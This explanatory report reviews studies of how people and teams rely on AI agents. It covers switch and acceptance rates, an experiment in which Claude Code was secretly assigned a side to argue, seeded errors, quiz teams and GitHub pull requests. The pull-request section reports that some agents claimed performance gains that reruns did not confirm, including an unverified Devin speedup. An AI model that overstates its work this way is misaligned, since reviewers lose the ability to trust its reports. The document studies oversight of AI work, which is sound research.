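Suppose Maya and Tom each disagree with the agent about whether 100 complaints belong under "repairs" or "deposits". The agent is right about 70, and because there are only two categories, the person's first answer is right about the other 30. Maya and Tom each switch to the agent's answer 70 times.

| | Switches when the agent is right (of 70) | Switches when the agent is wrong (of 30) | Switch rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct final answers |
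|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 65 | 5 | 70% | 17% | 7% | 90 |
| Tom | 49 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58 |
| Someone who always switches | 70 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Someone who never switches | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30 |

Maya can usually tell when the agent is right, and she ends up with more correct answers than either she or the agent had at first. Tom switches to the agent's answer just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. He ends up with 58 correct answers, fewer than if he had always accepted the agent's answer.

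The general relationship explains why the switch rate can't distinguish them. If p is the share of disagreements in which the agent is right, then

switch rate = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × over-reliance

When p is 0.7, many combinations of over-reliance and under-reliance produce a switch rate of 70 per cent, so a researcher who knows only the switch rate cannot calculate the amount of either.

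A high rate of over-reliance doesn't prove bad judgment either. If Tom can't tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones without spending all week checking them, his best policy is to accept every answer. His over-reliance rate would be 100 per cent, but he would get 12 more answers right than he does now. Accepting every answer would be a mistake if a quick look at the complaint would show him whether the agent was right.

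These figures also leave out cases in which the person and the agent agreed from the start. If both put a complaint in the same wrong category, the figures don't include that error.

### Analysts whose agents took sides at random

Many decisions in a shared work product have no single correct answer. For example, Maya and Tom could reasonably measure rents from new adverts or from what all tenants pay. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on such choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts can delegate the code and calculations to an agent without deferring to it on the decisions that matter.

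The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to estimate how much an advice programme had raised productivity on the farms of an invented cooperative. Each then had to recommend expanding or ending the programme. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

The job included four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

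Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the adoption rate for each decision:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
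| How to compare farms | By their level of productivity, with adjustments, or by how it changed over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only farms in the programme | 81% |

On average, analysts side with the agent 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would do so about half the time by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the result as a difference of 72 percentage points. If analysts choose an option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favours it and 14 per cent when the agent opposes it, the agent's position accounts for the difference.

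The coin flip makes it possible to estimate how often the agent changed the analysts' decisions, which can't be done from a record of accepted suggestions alone. Analysts went against the agent in 14 of every 100 decisions, and in about another 14 they probably chose its option but would have done so anyway. This assumes that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it. In the remaining 72, a different coin flip would have produced a different analysis.

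#### Switching, and having nothing to switch from

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one. Mediafax reports that they changed their choice in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed (the switch rate) and in 6 per cent when it agreed. People changed their minds so rarely without opposition from the agent that ordinary second thoughts explain little of the switching. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference between the two rates at 53 points.

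However, the 60 per cent probably comes from a few dozen cases at most. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its side first in 77 per cent of the 200 decisions, which leaves at most 46 in which an analyst spoke first.

In the other decisions, the analyst had no recorded position to switch from. In 39 per cent of all decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This fits the part of the definition of deference about not forming a judgment. Neither a switch rate nor weight of advice can detect it, and researchers can detect it here only because they randomised the agent's position.

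#### Borrowed arguments and little credit

After the task, the analysts explained their choices. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced their decisions about as much as it had influenced the decisions of analysts who gave it more of the credit.

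Repeating an agent's argument doesn't prove deference, because someone who weighed the argument and found it convincing would repeat it too. A person explaining a statistical method also normally gives reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* similarly objects that following sound reasoning isn't the same as giving up one's independence. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

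One good reason not to measure deference with a survey is that people may misreport what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The price influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

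#### Influence on the final recommendation

The researchers also randomised which side the agent took on the last question, whether to expand the programme. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured ending the programme. The main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics, estimated an effect of 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

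A simpler analysis gave a p-value of 0.037. TecnoAndroid notes that both values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values, so the evidence for direct influence on the recommendation is weak.

At this stage the analysts also had their own estimate, and the cooperative's board had said that the programme was worth expanding if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. But their estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations using only the sides that coin flips had assigned on those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

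This analysis was not planned in advance, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds up, an agent can shape a conclusion without arguing for it. For example, the drafting agent might persuade Maya to use a measure that makes the city's rents look affordable, and she might then decide for herself whether to call them unaffordable.

#### What the coin flips can establish

The experiment gives strong evidence that an agent can determine which of two reasonable options an expert chooses. It can't measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because neither option was wrong. Each analyst also worked alone with one agent and had no colleague who might have asked about the other option.

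The researchers gave the agent a side to promote, so its influence may be weaker in ordinary use. But agents also favour certain options without being told to. An agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of test runs. If ten charities use that agent, they may all measure rents the same way and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Deference is also hard to study from ordinary work records when the agent always favours the same option, because nobody can tell whether the people who chose it were following the agent or already preferred it.

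The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with 50 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and the product they studied belonged to the company that employed or funded them.

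The analysts may have had some reason to rely on the agent. Three of the 50 who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of another 11 who worked without AI. But those 11 had chosen not to use AI and were less experienced on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors. Even if the agent did prevent errors, being good at writing correct code would not make it a better judge of which farms to count.

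KIberblick recommends that people write down which way they lean before prompting the agent, and that they ask it for the best argument on the other side. The note would also help measure deference, because calculating a switch rate requires the person's initial position.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where they know the agent is wrong. They can wait for it to make mistakes, but a good agent may make few, and researchers may not notice them all. In a seeded-error design, researchers insert mistakes themselves and count how many of those mistakes people accept.

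Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro used deliberately wrong AI suggestions in five experiments with 3,132 people, released in July 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's account of the research, participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw an AI suggestion, they were much less likely to do so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

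The analyst experiment could not detect this kind of harm. Some participants who would have said "I don't know" apparently gave a wrong answer with confidence. A switch rate would not have counted them either, because they had no earlier answer to abandon.

The experiments studied individuals who received suggestions, not people working with an agent on a shared product. The suggestions were always wrong, so rejecting them was always correct. Researchers therefore can't use these experiments to measure under-reliance, or to tell a careful reader from someone who rejects every AI suggestion. A better test of the advice team would mix correct and incorrect work.

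Suppose Maya takes 40 totals from the checked table of last year's complaints and changes 10 of them. Tom reviews all 40 as the agent's work. He catches four of the 10 errors and accepts the other six, so his over-reliance is 60 per cent. He also changes three of the 30 correct totals, so his under-reliance is 10 per cent.

Some of the six errors Tom accepted may have been hard to spot, whoever made them. Maya therefore needs a comparison group that reviews the same totals without being told that they came from an agent. If people in that group accept five of the 10 errors on average, knowing that the totals came from an agent accounts for only about one of Tom's six. An experiment without this comparison can't separate how far people trust the agent from how well they proofread.

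The number of planted errors can also change how Tom behaves. If a quarter of the totals are wrong, he will probably notice a few and start checking everything, which he might never do with an agent that makes one mistake in 200. Maya should keep the altered table separate from the real one and tell Tom afterwards which totals she changed.

Planted errors, such as a wrong total, also don't measure the harm an agent can do by leaving something out. In a study that The Transmitter describes, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have been less careful where the software marked nothing and so gave them no suggestion to accept or reject. To test for this, Maya could remove a few complaints from the agent's list and see whether anyone notices.

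### People who share a team

In a team, Tom may change his answer because the agent persuaded him, or because it persuaded Maya and he followed her. To separate these effects, a researcher could ask each member for a private answer three times: before the agent contributes, immediately after it does, and after the team has talked. The change from the first answer to the second is the agent's direct effect on that person. The change from the second to the third includes the influence of colleagues and anything the agent adds during the discussion.

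Members of one team also tend to give similar answers, because they have heard the same arguments from the same agent, so four people in one team provide less information than four people from different teams. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of people in each team and r is the correlation between teammates' answers. The count stays the same when r is 0 and falls to one per team when r is 1, because teammates then all give the same answer.

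Take an experiment with 50 teams of four, or 200 people, and suppose that r is 0.2:

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

200 / 1.6 = 125

The 200 people provide as much information as 125 independent ones. If 60 per cent of them adopted the agent's position, a researcher who ignored the grouping into teams would report a margin of error of about 6.8 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 8.6. A small difference between two kinds of agent could therefore look reliable when it isn't.

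Researchers rarely know r before they begin, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. The same experiment would be equivalent to one with 174 independent people if r were 0.05, but only 80 if r were 0.5. Deference may well produce a high r, since one confident colleague who sides with the agent can lead the rest of the team to do the same.

Recruiting larger teams is an inefficient way to make up the loss. When r is 0.2, 400 participants provide as much information as about 167 independent people if they are in 50 teams of eight, but as much as 250 if they are in 100 teams of four. A team of any size provides no more information than 1/r independent people, which is five in this case.

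The same formula applies when one person makes several decisions. In the analyst experiment, 50 people made four decisions each, and an analyst who followed the agent on the first may have been more likely to follow it on the second. If the correlation between an analyst's decisions were 0.2, the 200 decisions would give as precise an estimate of the 86 per cent adoption rate as 125 decisions by 125 different analysts. When every member of a team makes several decisions, researchers would need a statistical model that allows for similar answers within each person and within each team.

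## How groups treat what agents contribute

The analysts who followed Claude Code's choices each worked alone with one agent on one task. Maya and Tom have two agents, which may agree with each other and disagree with them. They also have each other, so one can notice what the other has missed. They work on the same report for three weeks, long enough to review the agents' changes and learn how good those changes usually are. Each difference could make people defer to agents either more or less.

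### Advice from one, three or five AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked each of 348 online participants to make 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants first answered alone and were right 64 per cent of the time on average. They then read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI systems and answered again.

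The AI systems were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions about the case. Each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o only turned the reasons for their predictions into readable explanations. So the experiment concerns advice from AI, not work that people and AI produced together.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the subjects. Final accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent for income, and the median rose from 64 to 68 per cent for dating. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject, though the gain for dating narrowly missed significance. Each group had only about 30 people, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra two advisers.

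The number of advisers had no significant effect on the switch rate either, but agreement among them mattered much more. The table covers cases where a person had three advisers and first gave a different answer from the majority. Its last two columns are derived from how often people switched to correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice.

| Subject | Advice | Switch rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
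|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 79% | 10% |
| | Split two to one | 44% | 40% | 54% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 58% | 46% |
| | Split two to one | 28% | 25% | 69% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 63% | 68% | 41% |
| | Split two to one | 35% | 35% | 63% |

People switched their answers about twice as often when all three systems gave the same advice, but they were poor at telling good advice from bad. On the reoffending task, they switched to unanimous advice 54 per cent of the time when it was right and 58 per cent when it was wrong. Following unanimous advice still improved their accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks, because it was usually right.

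Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign which cases the advisers agreed on. The advisers probably agreed more often on clear cases, so people may have been responding partly to the case itself. Each person also saw few cases in which all three advisers were wrong, so the over-reliance figures are rough.

In the groups with five advisers, a single dissenter reduced the switch rate from 67 to 38 per cent for reoffending and from 65 to 42 per cent for dating. For income, the fall from 88 to 74 per cent was not significant. When the advisers split three to two, people became less confident and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

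People may follow a majority because they think it is more likely to be right, or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Participants gave both reasons: one wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while others felt pushed. But the average pressure rating was below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group, and people who felt more pressure clearly switched more in only one of the groups with several standard advisers. Most people probably treated agreement as evidence. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not detectably change accuracy or switching.

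An earlier experiment, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), found stronger signs of social pressure. People discussed social issues with either one agent or several. They felt more pressure with several agents, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. Because opinions on such issues can't be marked right or wrong, the experiment can't show whether people relied on the agents too much. Together, the two experiments suggest that a group of agents can influence people on questions of both fact and value, though perhaps for different reasons.

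### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Treating agreement as evidence makes sense if the advisers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a mistake by one says nothing about whether the others are wrong. The chance that at least two of them are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The majority is right 78 per cent of the time, although each of the three advisers is right only 70 per cent of the time. All three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7 per cent, so when all three agree, they are right 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or 93 per cent, of the time.

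Now suppose the three advisers are copies of one model and always give the same answer. That answer is right 70 per cent of the time, so someone who treats their agreement as 93 per cent reliable will trust them far too much.

Real copies fall somewhere in between. They can have different instructions and documents, and their answers vary somewhat from run to run. But they share their training, so they are likely to share many blind spots. For instance, when the agent in the analyst experiment had no assigned side, it mostly made the same choices in every test run.

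Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could create an "artificial majority" by replicating an AI system many times, which would be much harder with human advisers. Their experiment does not measure how people treat copies, because they chose trees that made different predictions.

Maya can easily make this mistake with two agents. Suppose the data agent misreads a footnote and puts the wrong base year in the rent table. If the drafting agent runs on the same model and checks the table only against the data agent's summary, its approval is almost no evidence that the table is right. Its approval is better evidence if it rebuilds one row from the statistics office's original file, though both agents could still misread the footnote in the same way. Tom would be a better second checker, if he reads the file before hearing what the agents found.

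### Quiz teams with two agents each

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied several people deciding together. The researchers held two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each of the 24 games, a team picked two agents from a pool of 16, which other competitors had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to judge them by the agents' play.

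The games had two kinds of question. In the first, any person or agent could buzz in and answer for the whole team. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one barred the team from trying again and could lose it five points. An agent therefore needed no one's approval to answer, which made it nearly an equal member. The people on the team could control it only by muting it for the rest of the game.

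A team that got the first question right earned a bonus question in three parts. The people conferred and agreed on an answer to each part. They then saw both agents' answers, explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer, on which the agents had no vote.

Gor and colleagues describe their data as 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about adopting an answer, but their data overview lists these figures as the numbers of responses to the two kinds of question. Teams actively muted an agent about 150 times and changed an answer about 450 times.

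#### When teams muted an agent

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their agents than they would have with the agents always active, and that they captured 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted its agents too much and lost points the agents would have earned.

Teams were worse at judging when to mute an agent. They did so later than was ideal in 73 per cent of cases, often after the agent had already lost them points. In another 18 per cent they muted it too early. This excessive distrust lasted longer than the excessive trust did, at an average of about ten questions in a game of 20.

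One striking mistake could be enough for a team to want an agent muted. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it immediately. Muted agents still gave advice on bonus questions, so a team that didn't trust an agent's judgment about when to answer could still use its knowledge. Maya could similarly take away an agent's permission to edit but still let it comment.

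#### What each reliance percentage is a share of

On the bonus questions, the people's first answer was right 42.6 per cent of the time, a randomly picked agent's answer 59.2 per cent, and the final answer 81.4 per cent. Even always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have given only 77.5 per cent. Some of the gain came from discussions that produced a correct answer neither the people nor the agents had given at first.

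Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.7 per cent and over-reliance of 1.5 per cent. Their formal definitions are narrower than the ones used for Maya's advisers, because they depend on what the people first answered:

| Measure | Cases that count | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | The people were wrong at first, and at least one agent's answer or explanation contained the right answer | The team kept its first answer |
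| Over-reliance | The people were right at first, and at least one agent was wrong | The team changed its answer |

However, the 3.7 per cent seems to be a share of all cases in which the people were wrong at first, including those in which neither agent could have helped. The people were wrong at first on 57.4 per cent of questions, and an agent had the right answer on 37.9 per cent of all questions while the people were wrong. In a separate row, Gor and colleagues report that people adopted a correct answer from an agent 94.4 per cent of the time, so they missed 5.6 per cent of their chances. These misses make up 2.1 per cent of all questions, or 3.7 per cent of those the people first got wrong. By the formal definition, under-reliance would then be 5.6 per cent.

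Both figures are low, but the 1.5 per cent for over-reliance leaves out most of the times teams accepted a wrong answer. In about half of all cases, people had no answer or were unsure of theirs. They then took an agent's answer 96.3 per cent of the time, and the AI was right in only 73.4 per cent of these cases. So on roughly 13 of every 100 questions, teams accepted a wrong answer from an agent when they had no correct answer of their own to give up.

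This may have been reasonable, because a wrong bonus answer carried no penalty and a team with no idea had good reason to try an agent's guess. Accepting an agent's guess as readily for a rent figure in a published report would be risky.

#### When an agent agreed with a team's mistake

Teams did much worse when one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 60.7 per cent of these cases according to the main results, or 57.6 per cent according to the introduction. If teams missed a correct answer on 2.1 per cent of the 1,440 questions, or about 30 times in all, there can't have been more than about 50 such cases. Still, the result fits the finding that people treat agreement as evidence, even when an agent is agreeing with an answer they gave themselves.

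Teams also abandoned correct answers more often when both agents gave the same wrong answer. They did so more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent overall. That is still far below the 58 to 79 per cent in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, where participants predicted whether a stranger would reoffend. The difference may arise because nobody can be certain of such a prediction, whereas quiz players who know an answer are often sure of it.

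How teams chose between agents is less clear. One of the paper's authors watched recordings and noted the reasons players gave. In the table of those reasons, agreement between agents accounts for 54.8 per cent of choices and players' own knowledge for 35 per cent. But in the commentary on the table, the figure for players' own knowledge is 75 per cent, so neither ranking is reliable.

Teams got better with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time in the first rounds and 87.5 per cent later. Frequent feedback probably helped, since players soon learned whether an agent had been right. Maya and Tom, by contrast, may not learn that a figure was wrong until a reader complains.

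#### Whether a second person helps

The tournament can't show whether groups rely on agents more wisely than individuals do, because nobody played alone with the agents. Gor and colleagues recorded only one agreed answer from each team before the advice, so a player might have known the right answer and failed to persuade the others, and the record would show only that the team was wrong. The record also can't show whether an agent persuaded everyone or persuaded one player who then won over the rest.

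A second person checking an agent's work could help or make little difference. Suppose Maya and Tom would each catch 60 per cent of the agent's errors. If they check separately and either can object, they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and catch 84 per cent. If Tom sees that Maya has approved the work and doesn't check it, they catch 60 per cent, no more than Maya would alone. In one Google team, members stayed silent after an agent replied to a request for help, which suggests that the second outcome is a real danger.

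### Agents' proposed changes to shared programs

Open-source software has the best long-term records of how groups treat agents' work. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, people and agents can both propose changes to a shared program through pull requests. The project's maintainers can comment on a pull request, ask for revisions, merge it into the program or close it.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents in a dataset called AIDev. The collection ended in June 2025, and later versions of the dataset are much larger. They compared 7,122 of these pull requests, all from popular projects, with about 6,600 from the same projects that they attributed to people.

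| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Median time to accept | Median time to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 hours | 27.6 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 hours | 93.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 hours | 4.6 hours |

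The first two columns don't add up to 100 per cent because some pull requests were still open. Excluding those raises Copilot's acceptance rate from 38 to 54 per cent, but the rate for people only from 77 to 83 per cent.

The gap in acceptance rates also varies between studies. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of them, compared with 91.0 per cent of human-written pull requests. When pull requests needed revision, the changes were similar in extent for both groups.

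Many of these agents were probably acting on request. Maintainers assign tasks to Copilot (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026), and AIDev does not separate the resulting pull requests from unprompted ones (*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, 2026). Many agents' pull requests also appear under the account of a developer who regularly works on the project (Farrag, *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 2026), so a merge may reflect trust in that developer as much as trust in the agent.

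#### Who reviews the changes

Codex's accepted changes were merged a median of 18 minutes after the pull request was opened. Li and colleagues see this as efficient but worry that the reviews may be superficial. However, the developer may have read the change carefully before opening the pull request, in which case the 18 minutes leaves out most of the review.

In Li and colleagues' sample, 58.2 per cent of agents' pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 75.3 per cent of people's. Agents' changes were therefore more likely to have a recorded review, but software wrote some of those reviews, so the figures don't settle whether people scrutinize agents' work more closely. GitHub's review bot, for instance, wrote 91 per cent of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. An agent and a reviewer from the same maker, perhaps running on the same model, may miss the same mistakes.

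*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares who reviews agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. Among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, AI alone reviewed 57.6 per cent, people and AI together 34.3 per cent, and people alone 8.1 per cent. People alone reviewed 25.2 per cent of people's pull requests. About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on people's changes, so people reviewing agents' work were often directing an agent as well as judging the contribution.

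Reviewers also supplied knowledge of the project. Farrag describes one who told an agent that most people on the project used a different function, defined in a file outside the agent's change. At least 6.5 per cent of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named something in the project outside the change. Such comments were more common in larger projects. But people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the study offers little evidence that agents need this help much more than people do.

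#### Why maintainers reject changes

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 pull requests by agents from popular projects, each with at least one comment from a person. Of the 353 that maintainers had rejected, 35.7 per cent showed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that did not pass its tests. Another 31.2 per cent failed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change or the discussion going quiet. The remaining 33.1 per cent had no visible reason for rejection.

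Clear failures made up 48 per cent of Codex's rejected pull requests but only 24 per cent of Devin's, although maintainers rejected a much larger share of Devin's pull requests overall. Treating every rejection as a mistake by the agent would therefore exaggerate Devin's errors most.

A merge also doesn't show how much review the code needed or received. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 15.4 per cent needed feedback or code changes from a reviewer. In 79.1 per cent, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made any change. The code may have been good, someone may have corrected it earlier, or nobody may have looked closely.

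Other counts of the reasons for rejection differ because they cover different tasks and samples. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which maintainers rejected 46.4 per cent of agents' bug fixes. The researchers grouped 306 unmerged fixes under 14 reasons, including relevance and technical problems. According to Farrag, one study of rejected pull requests found mostly abandonment, duplicates and failed tests, while another found mostly code that did not work. The second study considered only rejections with review comments. People presumably comment more when there is a fault to explain, so such a sample will make agents look less competent.

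#### Running the code again

An acceptance rate can't show whether maintainers made the right decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to finding out by examining 1,262 changes proposed by agents and meant to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57 per cent of the changes they decided on and gave no reason for 61 per cent of their rejections.

The researchers then reran some of the changes. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than the agent claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected changes, six delivered the claimed improvement.

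Maintainers accepted some changes that did not work as claimed and rejected some that did, but these results don't give rates of over-reliance or under-reliance. The researchers took the rejected changes from those that reported a measurement and the merged changes from those that altered a test, so neither sample represents its whole group. The reruns of rejected changes were also a small pilot. And a maintainer may have had a good reason to reject a faster version, for example that it was harder to maintain.

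One merged change shows how an agent's claim can pass review. Devin proposed a faster way to find free slots in a calendar program and reported that the time had dropped from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Within three minutes, one maintainer suggested a stricter test. Another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it, though nobody reported repeating the measurement.

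Maintainers' decisions followed an agent's history more closely than the content of its changes. As the agent's record in the project improved, the acceptance rate rose from 31–37 per cent to 70 per cent. The rate also ranged from 33 to 84 per cent depending on how often the project had merged other agents' pull requests. Including tests or measurements made no detectable difference.

Relying on an agent's record is sensible if people checked the earlier changes. If they didn't, the record shows only that the project has accepted the agent's work before. Each unchecked merge then makes the next one look safer. Maya could make this mistake if she judges the data agent's accuracy by how many of its tables the team has accepted. She should instead count the tables somebody has compared with the original data.

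### What an acceptance rate mixes together

An agent's acceptance rate depends partly on the kinds of task it gets. In Li and colleagues' comparison, maintainers accepted 88.6 per cent of documentation changes by Codex, 85.7 per cent of those by Claude Code and 76.5 per cent of those by people. Documentation made up 21.3 per cent of Codex's pull requests and 7.8 per cent of people's, while bug fixes made up 42.2 per cent of Copilot's. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher acceptance for maintenance work than for new features and bug fixes.

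Task type can even reverse a comparison. Take an invented agent and person who each propose 100 changes:

| | Documentation | New features | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 72 of 80 accepted (90%) | 10 of 20 accepted (50%) | 82% |
| Person | 19 of 20 accepted (95%) | 56 of 80 accepted (70%) | 75% |

The person does better on both kinds of work, but the agent has the higher overall rate because it mostly does the easier kind.

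The period studied also matters. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers 32 active weeks for Devin and 13 for Cursor, so a difference between the two may reflect when and where people used them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports higher merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin in the fourth quarter than in the first, and suggests that developers and agents were adapting to each other. Better models or less careful review could also produce this trend.

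Comparing acceptance rates for similar tasks from the same period would still not separate the quality of the changes from the maintainer's deference. As with the switch rate, a careful maintainer can have the same acceptance rate as one who accepts changes without looking at them. A low rate could likewise come from a maintainer correctly rejecting poor changes or closing good ones unread.

### Why some groups follow agents and others ignore them

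People deferred heavily to agents in some of these studies and neglected them in others. Analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, and people who saw three AI systems agree usually followed them. But quiz teams sometimes muted useful agents for half a game, maintainers closed many pull requests without comment, and at least one person at Google began to ignore Team Agent after its early mistakes. Differences between the situations could explain much of this variation.

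Expertise probably protects people most when they already know the answer. Quiz players kept a correct first answer 98 per cent of the time, but took an agent's answer almost every time they were unsure. The analysts were also experts, but they were choosing between two defensible options and often had no view when the agent proposed one. So Maya may resist an agent that misstates the deposit rules, which she knows by heart, but accept its way of measuring rents without much thought.

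The stakes also differed. A wrong bonus answer earned no points but had no penalty, so guessing was worthwhile. A maintainer who accepts bad code may have to repair it for years, while the loss from rejecting a good change is harder to see. Maintainers should be more reluctant to accept an agent's contribution, even if they trust the agent as much as the people answering bonus questions did.

The outcome when people do nothing may matter as much. An analyst had to use some method, and the agent had one ready, so resisting it took effort. A pull request stays out of the program until somebody merges it, so neglecting it takes no effort. If this explanation is right, the same busy team could defer to an agent that edits its report directly, leaving unchecked errors in place, and neglect one that only leaves suggestions, missing good corrections.

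These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways, and none of the studies varied these conditions separately. In a better test, researchers would give similar teams the same correct and incorrect changes to a shared report. They would randomly decide whether each change appeared under a person's name or an agent's, and whether it went in automatically or waited for approval. Because the quality of the changes would be the same in every condition, any difference in what the teams kept would come from how they treated the contributor or from the approval rule.
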